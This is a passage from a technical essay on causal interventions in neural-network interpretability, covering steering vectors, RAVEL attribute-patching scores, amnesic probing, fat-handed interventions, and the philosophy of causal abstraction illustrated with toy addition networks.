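Suppose a steering vector raises the logit difference in favour of a trait by 1, but also raises "A" over "B" by 1.5. The total effect is then 2.5 on prompts where "A" expresses the trait and −0.5 where "B" does. If the prompts are split evenly between the two, the average effect is 1, as intended, even though the vector steers away from the trait on half of them.

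Tan and colleagues suggest that their vectors encode such spurious factors. If so, the edits fail I3 for the trait. Alternatively, a vector might change only the trait, but the model might respond to the trait more strongly when one letter expresses it. The edit could then meet all four conditions, although its effect would depend on which letter expresses the trait. The reversals fit the first explanation better, because a weaker response would shrink the effect without changing its sign. A more direct test would be to add the vector to prompts whose options are unrelated to the trait, since the trait could not cause a shift towards one letter there.

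### Edits chosen for their effect

Some methods choose an edit by how well it produces the desired output. ROME searches for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, while penalising changes in how the model completes "{subject} is a". Distributed alignment search trains a direction in a similar way. A researcher may also try many attention heads and report the best one.

Choosing an edit by its effect creates a problem with I4 if a researcher tests the edit on the same prompts she used to choose it. Suppose each of 100 heads has an average effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and she averages over 25 prompts. Those averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, so if the heads vary independently, the best of the 100 will show an effect of about 0.5 by chance. Across repetitions of the experiment, her choice of edit depends on the other features of the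 test prompts, so the edit is not independent of other causes of the output.

On fresh prompts, the chosen head's expected effect is zero again. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* therefore chooses layers on one set of facts and tests them on another. Meng and colleagues' figures also show the selection effect. Restoring the last subject token's activation at the best layer for each fact brought the right answer's average probability to 19.5%, compared with about 17% when layer 15 was used for all facts. The 19.5% figure is correct for the best layer for each fact, but it would be too high for a layer chosen in advance.

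Testing an edit on fresh prompts can't show which route it uses. An edit that works through a spurious property present in every prompt will pass all such tests. Choosing edits by their output, as in distributed alignment search, makes such an edit more likely.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how badly this can mislead. The paper starts with an existing method that makes a model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method selects the heads whose activations best distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, and steers each along the difference between the two groups' average activations. On Alpaca-7B, with questions from a test of common misconceptions, steering these heads worked much better than steering random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

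Wang and Veitch then trained the edits to favour truthful answers, using different questions for training than for validation and testing. The trained edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of all the attention layers, but in many cases trained edits at 16 random heads did too. When they edited one randomly chosen head at a time, 5 of the 24 they tried matched the fine-tuned model, though none of the 5 distinguished truthful answers well. They suggest that the original comparison favoured the selected heads because it used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. Heads that poorly distinguish truthful from untruthful answers also yield noisy vectors.

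Wang and Veitch restricted where a trained edit could write, but its strength, unlike that of a plain steering vector, could depend on the outputs of all the heads in the same layer. An edit at one random head could therefore use information about truthfulness from the other heads, so the single-head results don't show that each head had enough information by itself. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote. Even so, a successful edit doesn't show where the model encodes truthfulness, because edits that wrote to quite different heads changed the model's answers equally well.

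## Changing one fact about a city and leaving the rest

An edit that changes a network's answer as intended may also have changed things nobody checked. In principle, researchers can check for this simply by asking the edited network further questions. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) turned this into a standard test in *RAVEL*. For example, they edit a language model's activations so that it places Paris in Japan, then check whether it still gives French as the language of Paris.

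### The test and its two scores

The test covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama2-7B and kept only entities and prompts on which the model is reliable. This left 800 cities and 90 prompt templates, on which the model is 97.1% accurate.

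Each edit patches part of the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. Suppose the target is the continent. The base prompt might be "Paris is in the continent of", and the source can be any sentence that mentions another city, such as "Tokyo is a large city". Patching the part that holds the continent should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same patch on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". Each target attribute gets two scores:

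Cause = share of patches after which the model gives the source city's value of the target attribute
Iso = share of patches after which the model keeps the base city's value of another attribute, averaged over the other attributes

The overall score is the average of the two. The table gives it for entities and for prompt templates that were not used in training.

| Method | What it patches | New entities | New prompts |
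|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal component analysis | Directions of greatest variation, selected by a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features, selected by a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions a linear classifier needs to predict the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | Single entries of the vector, chosen by the effect of patching them | 52.2 | 49.8 |
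| Distributed alignment search | Directions, chosen by the effect of patching them | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task binary mask | As for the binary mask, but also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task alignment search | As for alignment search, but also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that does nothing scores about 50, because its Cause score is near 0 and its Iso score is near 100. Full replacement and principal component analysis score lower than this, and the sparse autoencoder scores no higher.

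For the country of new cities, ordinary alignment search scored 83.8 on Cause but only 30.1 on Iso. The multi-task version raised Iso to 82.7 but lowered Cause to 65.6. With most methods, patching more dimensions also tended to raise Cause and lower Iso.

A high Iso score does not rule out a consistent side effect. If patching the country always changed the language but never the other four attributes, Iso would still be 80.

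### Fat-handed interventions

A fat-handed intervention on X also directly changes Z, another cause of Y, so it violates I3, the no-other-route condition. The name suggests a hand so large that it presses two switches when reaching for one.

An intervention on X that also changes Z can still be a good one for studying Y if Z has no effect on Y. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* defines a stricter notion, the direct intervention, whose effects on every variable run through the target. I3 requires this only for effects on Y. If Z changes only because X changed, the change in Z is one of X's effects.

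Philosophers of science also use the term "fat-handed" when variables are hard to change separately. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses fat-handed interventions to explain how a mechanism relates to its parts without treating that relation as causal.

In RAVEL, let X be the model's record of the country at the edited token, and let Y be its answer to a question about the country. The model might also record the language and use it as a clue, since a city where people speak Japanese is very probably in Japan. A patch that changes both records may then produce "Japan" partly through the language. The Cause score counts this as a success, but the Iso score can reveal the problem, because the model will also answer "Japanese" when asked about the language.

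Iso therefore measures fat-handedness only indirectly. It shows that another attribute changed, but not whether that attribute affects the answer about the country. The researcher can test this by patching the language alone and seeing whether the country changes. She also needs to know how the original patch changed the language.

### Why the language changes with the country

Suppose that patching the country from Tokyo into Paris also changes the language to "Japanese". The patched directions may hold part of the language record, so the edit changes the language directly. The edit then fails I3 if the language record also affects the answer about the country. Alternatively, the edit may change only the country record, and later layers may compute the language from it. I3 allows this, so the edit could still be an ideal intervention on the country despite its poor Iso score.

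A researcher can separate these explanations by using two cities that share a country but not a language. Zurich and Geneva are both in Switzerland, but people mainly speak German in Zurich and French in Geneva. Patching the country from Zurich into Geneva should change nothing if the edit affects only the country. If the model now gives German as the language of Geneva, the edit must have changed the language directly. The patch acts as a placebo because it repeats the procedure without changing X. The test works only if the model represents Switzerland the same way for both cities.

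She can also patch the country from Tokyo into Paris and immediately reset the language record to its original value. Let v and w be the directions for country and language at the edited layer, each of length 1. If the patch adds av to the activation, the coordinate along w changes by a(v · w). To undo this without disturbing the country, she adds

−a(v · w) × (w − (v · w)v) / (1 − (v · w)²)

For example, with v = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 5, the patch adds (5, 0), which raises the language coordinate by 3. Then adding (0, −3.75) cancels this increase without changing the country coordinate.

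| Experiment | If the edit changes language directly | If later layers derive language from country |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the country from Zurich into Geneva | "German" | "French" |
| Patch the country from Tokyo into Paris, then reset the language | "French" | "Japanese" |

Like path patching, the second experiment holds fixed the variables that are not on the path under study. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) describes this procedure in its account of Woodward's theory. The experiment can mislead if w misses part of the language record, because the answer "Japanese" may then come from the part she did not reset.

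Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with either a shared record of country and language or a model that derives language from country. The two attributes were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model and not in the search. With ordinary alignment search, patching either attribute also changed the other. A shared record could produce this two-way effect, but so could a one-way dependence of language on country, because alignment search selects for any direction that changes the target. If the model derives language from country, a search for the language may find the country record, and patching that record would change both.

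Multi-task training should keep an edit to one attribute from changing the others. It lowered the Cause score for language more than for any other city attribute, from 54.0 to 20.0 on new prompts. We would expect this drop if the edited layer has little information about language that is separate from its information about country. We can't tell from the drop whether the layer represents language and country together or whether later layers compute one from the other.

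The results for different layers are also ambiguous. With multi-task alignment search, the Iso score for country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually disentangles the attributes. However, patching at a later layer leaves the model fewer layers in which to compute other attributes from the new country, so Iso could rise even if the attributes were equally disentangled at every layer.

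Time zones are a clearer case of dependence. Huang and colleagues report that patching the continent changed the time zone 62% of the time. Many time zones have names that include the continent, such as "Asia/Shanghai", so it makes sense that the answer changes when the patch moves a city to Asia.

### Later scores on the same test

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose which tokens and directions to patch, given a description such as "the country of a city". On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 over the five entity types, compared with 76.0 for multi-task alignment search. For cities, it scored 70.8 on Cause and 93.9 on Iso, compared with 55.8 and 77.9 for multi-task alignment search.

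A network that chooses the edit could get perfect scores without finding where the model records the target attribute. It could apply a strong patch whenever the question is about that attribute and do nothing otherwise. This would violate I4, the independence condition, because whether the edit acts would depend on the question, which also affects the answer. Sun and colleagues prevented this by hiding the words that reveal the question from that network.

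Some doubt remains about whether the best version has found where the model keeps an attribute. It usually reads the value from the last token of the source city's name but writes it to the second-last token of the base city's name. Sun and colleagues point out that it should read and write in the same place if it has found the right location. A version designed to treat the two prompts alike scored 76.9, hardly more than the older method. Training that version on all entity types at once gave an average of 54.8, although its mean Cause score was only about 12.

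A 2025 competition used the country, continent and language of cities, and combined successful changes and successful preservation into one accuracy. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these results for the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Alignment search | 83 | 64 | 70 |
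| Alignment search with a simple non-linear step | 89 | 79 | 79 |

Arad and colleagues warn that flexible enough non-linear methods can find almost any feature, even one the model doesn't have. The higher accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the model than it seems, unless the same method fails on models that lack the feature.

Researchers also use the test on sparse autoencoders. *C²R* (2026) found that an added training constraint made little difference to the average of Cause and Iso. Two autoencoders with the same average can still differ in how fat-handed they are, since one may change the target more often while the other preserves more of the other facts.

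### Removing a property

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property at all by trying to remove it from the activation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to remove properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They used iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly training a linear probe to predict the property and removing the directions it used, until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

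Elazar and colleagues then measured how often BERT's final layer could still identify the word at each position. In the experiments below, the input included that word, so accuracy before any removal was about 94%. For one control, they removed the same number of random directions, and for another, they gave the removed labels back and retrained the output layer.

| Property removed | Directions | Accuracy after removal | After random removal | After giving the labels back |
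|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information didn't hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues therefore conclude that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the property.

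If the removal also takes out a correlated property, the edit fails I3 for the intended property, because the correlated property may affect the output by its own route. If the removal leaves part of the intended property behind, the edit fails I2, the switch condition, because that part still depends on the prompt. If the removal misses everything the model uses as a record of the property, the edit also fails I1, the fixing condition.

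Experiments on BERT give some evidence of incomplete removal. When Elazar and colleagues removed the basic part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. The later layers had probably rebuilt the property from information that linear probes cannot read.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that both errors can occur even under favourable conditions. They assume the property has its own coordinates, which are enough to predict it perfectly. A probe that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest example, may still use other coordinates if they correlate with the property in the examples near the boundary.

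For example, one of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove is whether the first sentence contains a negation word such as "never". Suppose the first coordinate records contradiction and the second records negation.

| Sentence | Activation | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| No contradiction, no negation | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
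| No contradiction, negation | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Contradiction, no negation | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second coordinate alone separates sentences with and without negation, with a margin of 1. But the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives a margin of about 1.41, so the probe uses that direction instead. Removing it erases the difference between contradiction and no contradiction in the first two rows. In the last two rows, the second coordinate still shows whether the sentence contains a negation word. A classifier that reads only the first coordinate now does worse, although it never used negation.

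Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks. They trained "clean" classifiers only on examples with a single value of the property, so the property could not help predict the label. On the contradiction task, repeatedly removing negation reduced a clean classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation correlated with the task label in the data used for removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on negation.

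Stopping the removal sooner doesn't reliably help. In an artificial task where the correct label and the unwanted property agreed on 80% of examples, the classifier relied on the property more when its accuracy first dropped than it had before any removal. Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to make a probe fail. It left part of the property behind on the contradiction task and barely reduced reliance on it in the other datasets.

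These findings weaken Elazar and colleagues' positive results more than their null ones. Removing part of speech lowered accuracy to 61.9%, but part of that drop might come from also removing correlated properties. When accuracy doesn't fall, as when information about the start of a phrase was removed, removing too much is a less likely explanation, but the model may have been using information the probes missed.

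### What control edits can show

Random removal tests whether losing any 264 directions would do as much damage as losing those that predict part of speech. In BERT, random removal did much less damage, but removing the same number of directions doesn't guarantee an equally large change to the vector. Removing 264 directions chosen uniformly at random from BERT's 768 dimensions takes away about 34% of a vector's squared length on average, while removing directions chosen by a probe may take away much more. A better control would move vectors as far as the probe-based removal does. Even that control would not show whether losing part of speech or a correlated property caused the damage.

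Giving the labels back only partly addresses that problem. If accuracy recovers, the labels are enough for the retrained layer to compensate for the removal, but the removal may still have taken other information, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Recovery should also be measured against the accuracy with the labels added and nothing removed, which was around 97% or 98%, 3 to 4 points above the original. The 92.7% for detailed part of speech is therefore about 5 points short of full recovery, although it is only 1.4 points below the original accuracy.

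Measuring attributes that should not change is a more direct test for side effects, but it covers only the listed attributes. An edit could change a model's representation of a city's climate without affecting any RAVEL score. The scores also count only changed answers. If an edit raises the probability of "Japanese" from 1% to 40% but "French" remains the top answer, the language counts as preserved under Iso. Comparing probabilities would reveal the change.

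Researchers can also test a method on a network known not to use the property, such as Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers. If the edit still changes that network's output, similar changes in other networks are poor evidence that they use the property. Passing this test is less conclusive, because the properties that correlate in the activations may differ between networks.

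## Concepts and the activations that realise them

A researcher who patches a city's country can in principle leave its language unchanged, because the two are separate attributes. But nobody can change a concept, such as a sum, without changing the vector that represents it, and that vector also causes the output. If Woodward's conditions are read strictly, they therefore seem to rule out any intervention on the sum.

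### A network that adds three numbers

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose it as the foundation for interpretability research. They want to establish when a description people can understand is faithful to a neural network's low-level details.

Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their total. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network adds the first two numbers before it adds the third. She writes this hypothesis as a high-level model:

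S = a + b
w = c
y = S + w

She then needs an alignment, which says which part of the network plays the role of each variable. The network has three hidden neurons, L1, L2 and L3, and she pairs S with L3 and w with L1. To test the pairing of S with L3, she makes the same swap in the model and in the network:

1. She runs the model on 1, 3, 5, which gives S = 4 and y = 9.
2. She runs it on 4, 5, 6, which gives S = 9 and y = 15.
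3. She puts the second value of S into the first run. The model now returns 9 + 5 = 14.
4. She runs the network on both inputs and copies L3 from the second run into the first.

If the network also returns 14, this is evidence that L3 carries the sum of the first two numbers. Interchange intervention accuracy, used in distributed alignment search, is the share of such swaps for which the two outputs match.

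A network can add perfectly and still fail this test. Suppose that S is carried by a vector of two hidden units, h = (a, b), which hold the first two numbers, so that S = h₁ + h₂. Compare two networks:

plain network: y = h₁ + h₂ + c
lopsided network: y = h₁ + 1.5h₂ + c − 0.5b

In the lopsided network, b also reaches the output directly, which corrects for the excess weight on h₂. Both networks return a + b + c on every input. But if the researcher copies h from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, the plain network returns 14 and the lopsided one returns 4 + 7.5 + 5 − 1.5 = 15. After such a copy, the lopsided network agrees with the model only when the two inputs have the same second number. If the inputs are random digits, this happens for one pair in ten, so the network scores 10% on interchange interventions despite scoring 100% on addition.

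### The argument that the concept causes nothing

One variable supervenes on another if the first can't change unless the second changes. The sum S supervenes on h, but several vectors realise the same sum, since (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3) all add up to 3.

Philosophers know this situation from the debate about mental causes. A decision presumably supervenes on a process in the brain, and the brain process is enough to move the arm, so it is unclear what the decision contributes. Some philosophers hoped that Woodward's theory would show that decisions do cause actions. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that the 2003 definition implies the opposite. Applied to the plain network, the argument runs as follows:

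1. S and h are different variables, and neither causes the other, because supervenience is not a causal relation.
2. S can't change unless h changes.
3. h causes y, by a path that doesn't go through S.
4. I4, the independence condition, therefore requires any intervention on S with respect to y to be independent of h.
5. By step 2, anything that changes S will correlate with a change in h.
6. So no intervention on S with respect to y is possible, and on Woodward's theory S doesn't cause y.

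I3, the no-other-route condition, also fails, because the edit affects y through h. Leaving h out of the model doesn't help, because I4 covers every cause of the outcome, including those the researcher hasn't given a variable.

Baumgartner thinks that the argument is valid but its conclusion is false. Whether large-scale properties have small-scale effects is a scientific question that a definition shouldn't settle in advance. So one of the premises must be wrong, either Woodward's definition or the assumption that the concept is distinct from what realises it.

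### Woodward's exemption and Baumgartner's reply

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, answers that such arguments are mistaken about what an experimenter should hold fixed. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, sets out the revised definition. It keeps I1 and I2 and adds an exemption to the other two conditions:

- Revised I3: every directed path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
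- Revised I4: I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except those on a path through X or through such a variable.

An edit to h now counts as an intervention on S. Woodward also no longer requires the experimenter to hold h fixed when testing whether S is a direct cause.

Ordinary research supports the exemption. Researchers testing whether a drug cures a disease don't try to vary the drug while keeping its chemistry the same. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon pecks at red things, including scarlet ones. Nobody can make a scarlet thing stop being red while it stays scarlet, but that doesn't show that redness has no effect on the pigeon.

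A simpler repair would apply the conditions only to the variables in the researcher's model, so they would not apply to h if she left it out. Baumgartner shows that this allows ordinary confounding. The experimenter who sets the barometer needle to match the air pressure would meet all four conditions if she left pressure out of her model.

*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) also keeps S and h apart, but does so by restricting which models are allowed. It must be possible to set any of the variables in a model, short of all of them at once, to any combination of their values. A model that contains both S and h breaks this rule, because no edit can make h equal to (1, 2) and S equal to 7. Weslake concludes that interventionism rejects the exclusion argument, but that doing so exposes a weakness in interventionism. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) discusses another version of the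 argument, by Alexander Gebharter, which derives exclusion from causal Bayesian networks, the mathematical framework on which interventionism relies.

Baumgartner has two objections to the exemption. One is that no experiment could support it. Suppose one description of the plain network has both S and h causing y, and another has only h causing y. Their predictions would differ only if someone changed S while holding h fixed, which is impossible. Yet the revised definition always selects the description in which S is a cause. Woodward replies that the two descriptions don't differ, since on his theory there is "no causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". Baumgartner answers that the arrow from S to y is then only a convention, and that one could equally choose to draw as few arrows as possible, which would leave it out.

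The other objection is that the analogies don't fit the mind. Redness is nothing over and above the shades of red, and a drug's visible properties come from its chemistry, so neither can have a separate effect that confounds the results. But the philosophers who wanted to use Woodward's account hold that the mind is not reducible to the brain. If the mind has effects of its own, an experiment that changes both can't show which of them produced the result.

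This second objection is weak for networks if the researcher defines the concept as a function of the activations. S is then h₁ + h₂, and the program contains no other S that could act separately. The first objection is correct but matters little, because the arrow from S to y summarises what h does and the researcher can check whether the summary is accurate.

### Edits that change two levels at once

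A related debate concerns mechanisms, such as the transistors that make an amplifier work. According to the philosopher Carl Craver, a part belongs to a mechanism if an ideal intervention on the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and an ideal intervention on the whole changes the part. In *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms*, Felipe Romero points out that this account seems inconsistent with two other popular views. Under Woodward's theory, such interventions would show that parts and wholes cause each other, but many philosophers have argued that causation between levels makes no sense. Romero's solution is to treat the interventions as fat-handed, meaning that a single edit changes both levels without either causing the other.

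On this view, writing (2, 3) into h changes the vector and the sum together, so the change in the vector is not a side effect that a more precise edit could avoid.

However, fat-handed interventions are poor evidence about which parts matter. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, imagine a hammer blow that hits both an amplifier's transistor and a disconnected heat sink. The amplifier stops amplifying, but not because the heat sink was hit. Woodward's exemption doesn't help to find the relevant parts, because applying it requires already knowing which parts the whole supervenes on.

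Baumgartner and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of edit, the horizontally surgical intervention. Such an edit to a part may change the whole at the same moment, but it directly changes at most one part on each lower level. They prove that if it changes both the part and the whole, the part helps to constitute the whole. The proof assumes that any change in the whole comes with a simultaneous change in at least one of its constituents on every lower level. If the edited part were not a constituent, some other part on its level would have to change too. Simultaneous changes can't cause one another, so the edit would have to change both parts directly and would not be horizontally surgical.

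Starting from h = (1, 2), a researcher can raise the sum h₁ + h₂ to 5 by changing h₁ alone, which gives (3, 2), or h₂ alone, which gives (1, 4). Both edits are horizontally surgical, whereas writing (2, 3), which changes both, is not. But which edits are surgical depends on what she counts as a part. If she describes the same vector by the sum and the difference h₁ − h₂, writing (2, 3) changes only the sum, while the other two edits change the difference too. Baumgartner and colleagues assume that it is clear in advance which behaviours are genuine parts and which are arbitrary groupings. In a network this is often unclear, as the dispute between Makelov and Wu about rotated hidden units shows.

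### Four ways to make the sum five

Suppose the lopsided network receives a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1. The terms c and −0.5b cancel, so y = h₁ + 1.5h₂ = 4, the correct total. The high-level model predicts that setting S to 5 will give y = 5 + 1 = 6. The table shows what the network does.

| Vector written | S | y | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), unedited | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 5 | 6.5 | +2.5 |
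| (1, 4) | 5 | 7 | +3 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | +1 |
| (3, 2) | 5 | 6 | +2 |

All four edits are ideal interventions on h, and by the revised definition they are also interventions that set S to 5. The exemption explains how an edit to h can count as an intervention on S, but setting S to 5 can still have different effects on y. On this input y = S + 0.5h₂, so if the researcher can write any values to h, she can set S to 5 and get any output. For example, writing (9, −4) raises S to 5 but lowers y to 3.

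Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) call such a manipulation ambiguous and use the clinical trial on total cholesterol as their example. Dong points out that holding one component fixed doesn't remove the ambiguity. An experimenter who changes the total while keeping one kind of cholesterol constant is intervening on the other kind. Similarly, setting (h₁, h₂) to (3, 2) gives the predicted output of 6, but it is an intervention on h₁ because it holds h₂ at 2.

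Some epidemiologists call an intervention well defined only if different ways of setting X to the same value lead to roughly the same distribution of outcomes. Dong thinks this requirement conflates two kinds of inconsistency. Two studies may get different results because X has no single effect on Y, in which case the researchers may have to replace X with finer variables. They may also get different results because one study used a flawed intervention, in which case X may be a good variable. Two patches that write the same value of a concept can produce different outputs for the same two reasons. If one patch changed something that isn't part of the concept, a better edit would remove the difference, but no better edit exists in the lopsided network.

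Dong accepts that coarse variables are sometimes suitable, because they are easier to measure and can reveal patterns that hold across many cases. For example, the number of species in a habitat has no uniform effect on the habitat's stability, but it may have one among habitats where species interact in similar ways. The sum in the lopsided network behaves similarly, since every swap agrees with the high-level model if the researcher uses only inputs whose second number is 2.

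An interchange intervention hides the ambiguity because it uses whatever vector the source input produces. With the same base input, a source that starts with 5 and 0 makes the network return 5, and one that starts with 1 and 4 makes it return 7. If all six pairs of digits that add up to 5 are equally common among the sources, the average output is 6.25. Sources with larger second numbers would give a higher average, just as the measured effect of total cholesterol depends on the diets the trial prescribes.

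### Requiring every realisation to behave alike

Causal abstraction rules out this ambiguity by its definition of a correct high-level model. In what Geiger and colleagues call a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables and a function that turns their values into its value. For S, the group is h₁ and h₂ and the function is addition. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the high-level model, and let ω translate edits in the same way. The high-level model is then exactly right if, for every edit i under consideration,

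τ(the network's state after i) = the high-level model's state after ω(i)

The edits that write (2, 3), (1, 4), (5, 0) and (3, 2) all translate into the same high-level edit, "set S to 5", so the network must give the same output for each. The plain network meets this requirement, because its output is always S + c, but the lopsided network does not.

Geiger and colleagues break abstraction down into three operations. Marginalisation drops variables, such as a hidden neuron with no effect. Variable merge combines several variables into one, such as h₁ and h₂. Value merge treats different values of a variable as the same, such as (1, 2) and (2, 1) for the merged variable. An ambiguous manipulation results from a value merge that groups vectors with different effects.

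The definition also avoids the exclusion argument. S appears only in the high-level model and h only in the network, so no test requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Unlike the simpler repair that Baumgartner rejects, the definition doesn't let a researcher hide a confounder by leaving it out of a model. A high-level model in which the barometer needle causes storms would fail, because turning the needle in the detailed model doesn't change the weather.

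In practice nobody can try every edit. Interchange interventions test only the vectors that the chosen inputs produce, and Geiger and colleagues use the accuracy score to measure how close the high-level model is to being right. Two vectors that never occur in any run may realise the same sum but have quite different effects, and the score would not detect that difference.

A concept may also share its units with something else. Geiger and colleagues note that ordinary hard and soft interventions replace the whole equation for a unit, so they can't pick out a quantity that is spread over several units. They therefore allow edits that compute the new equation from the old one, which they call interventionals. For example, a researcher can set the sum to 5 and keep the difference between the units by

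h ← h + ½(5 − h₁ − h₂) × (1, 1)

which turns (1, 2) into (2, 3). The new value of h₁ still depends on its old value, so this is not a hard intervention on h₁. It is one on the sum, if she takes the sum and the difference as her variables. Distributed alignment search makes edits of this kind.

But she now has to decide what to keep. In the lopsided network, keeping the difference gives 6.5, while keeping h₂ gives (3, 2) and the predicted 6. If she copies only the sum from the source and always keeps h₂, then h₁ = S − b and

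y = (S − b) + 1.5b + c − 0.5b = S + c

With the new alignment, the network agrees with the high-level model on 100% of input pairs, up from 10% when she copied the whole vector, although nothing in the network has changed.

### Alignments that do the network's work

The more freedom a researcher has in choosing the alignment, the less a high score shows. Suppose a network's hidden units copy the first two inputs, h = (a, b), and its output is

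y = h₁h₂ + c

The network multiplies only at the output, but she claims that the hidden units already contain the product of the first two numbers. She can describe the hidden units by p = h₁h₂ and h₂, which loses no information as long as h₂ is not zero. With 2, 3, 1 as the base and 4, 6, 5 as the source, she sets p to 24 and keeps h₂ at 3. This makes h₁ equal to 8, and the network returns 8 × 3 + 1 = 25, as her claim predicts. The same works for every other pair of inputs without zeros, so the score is perfect even though the multiplication she attributes to the hidden units happens in her alignment.

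A linear alignment can do this for a sum but not for a product. The hidden units of the plain network also just copy the inputs, and the function h₁ + h₂ adds them. The alignment's perfect score correctly shows that the later computation uses the two numbers only through their sum, but not that the network has added them by the hidden layer.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, with sufficiently complex alignments, every network it tested reached a nearly perfect score, whether or not the network could do the task. With linear alignments, only the fully trained network came close, and the score rose and fell roughly with performance during training.

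A flexible enough alignment can match a network to an algorithm for a task the network can't do. A patched activation combines parts of two runs, and usually no single run would produce that combination. The alignment can match each new combination with some activation that happens to give the desired answer, as long as one exists, even if the network never produces it on an ordinary input. This is a more extreme form of the problem with directions that work by activating an otherwise idle unit.

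Restricting the search to linear alignments therefore makes the score informative, but it also assumes something about how networks represent concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes that earlier work on causal abstraction assumed that concepts correspond to individual units, while more recent work assumes that they correspond to linear directions. If a network uses a concept but represents it in some other way, a linear search will give a low score. A researcher who allows more complex alignments can check the result by fitting the same kind of alignment to an untrained copy of the network. An equally high score there would show that the alignment produced the score, rather than anything the network has learned.
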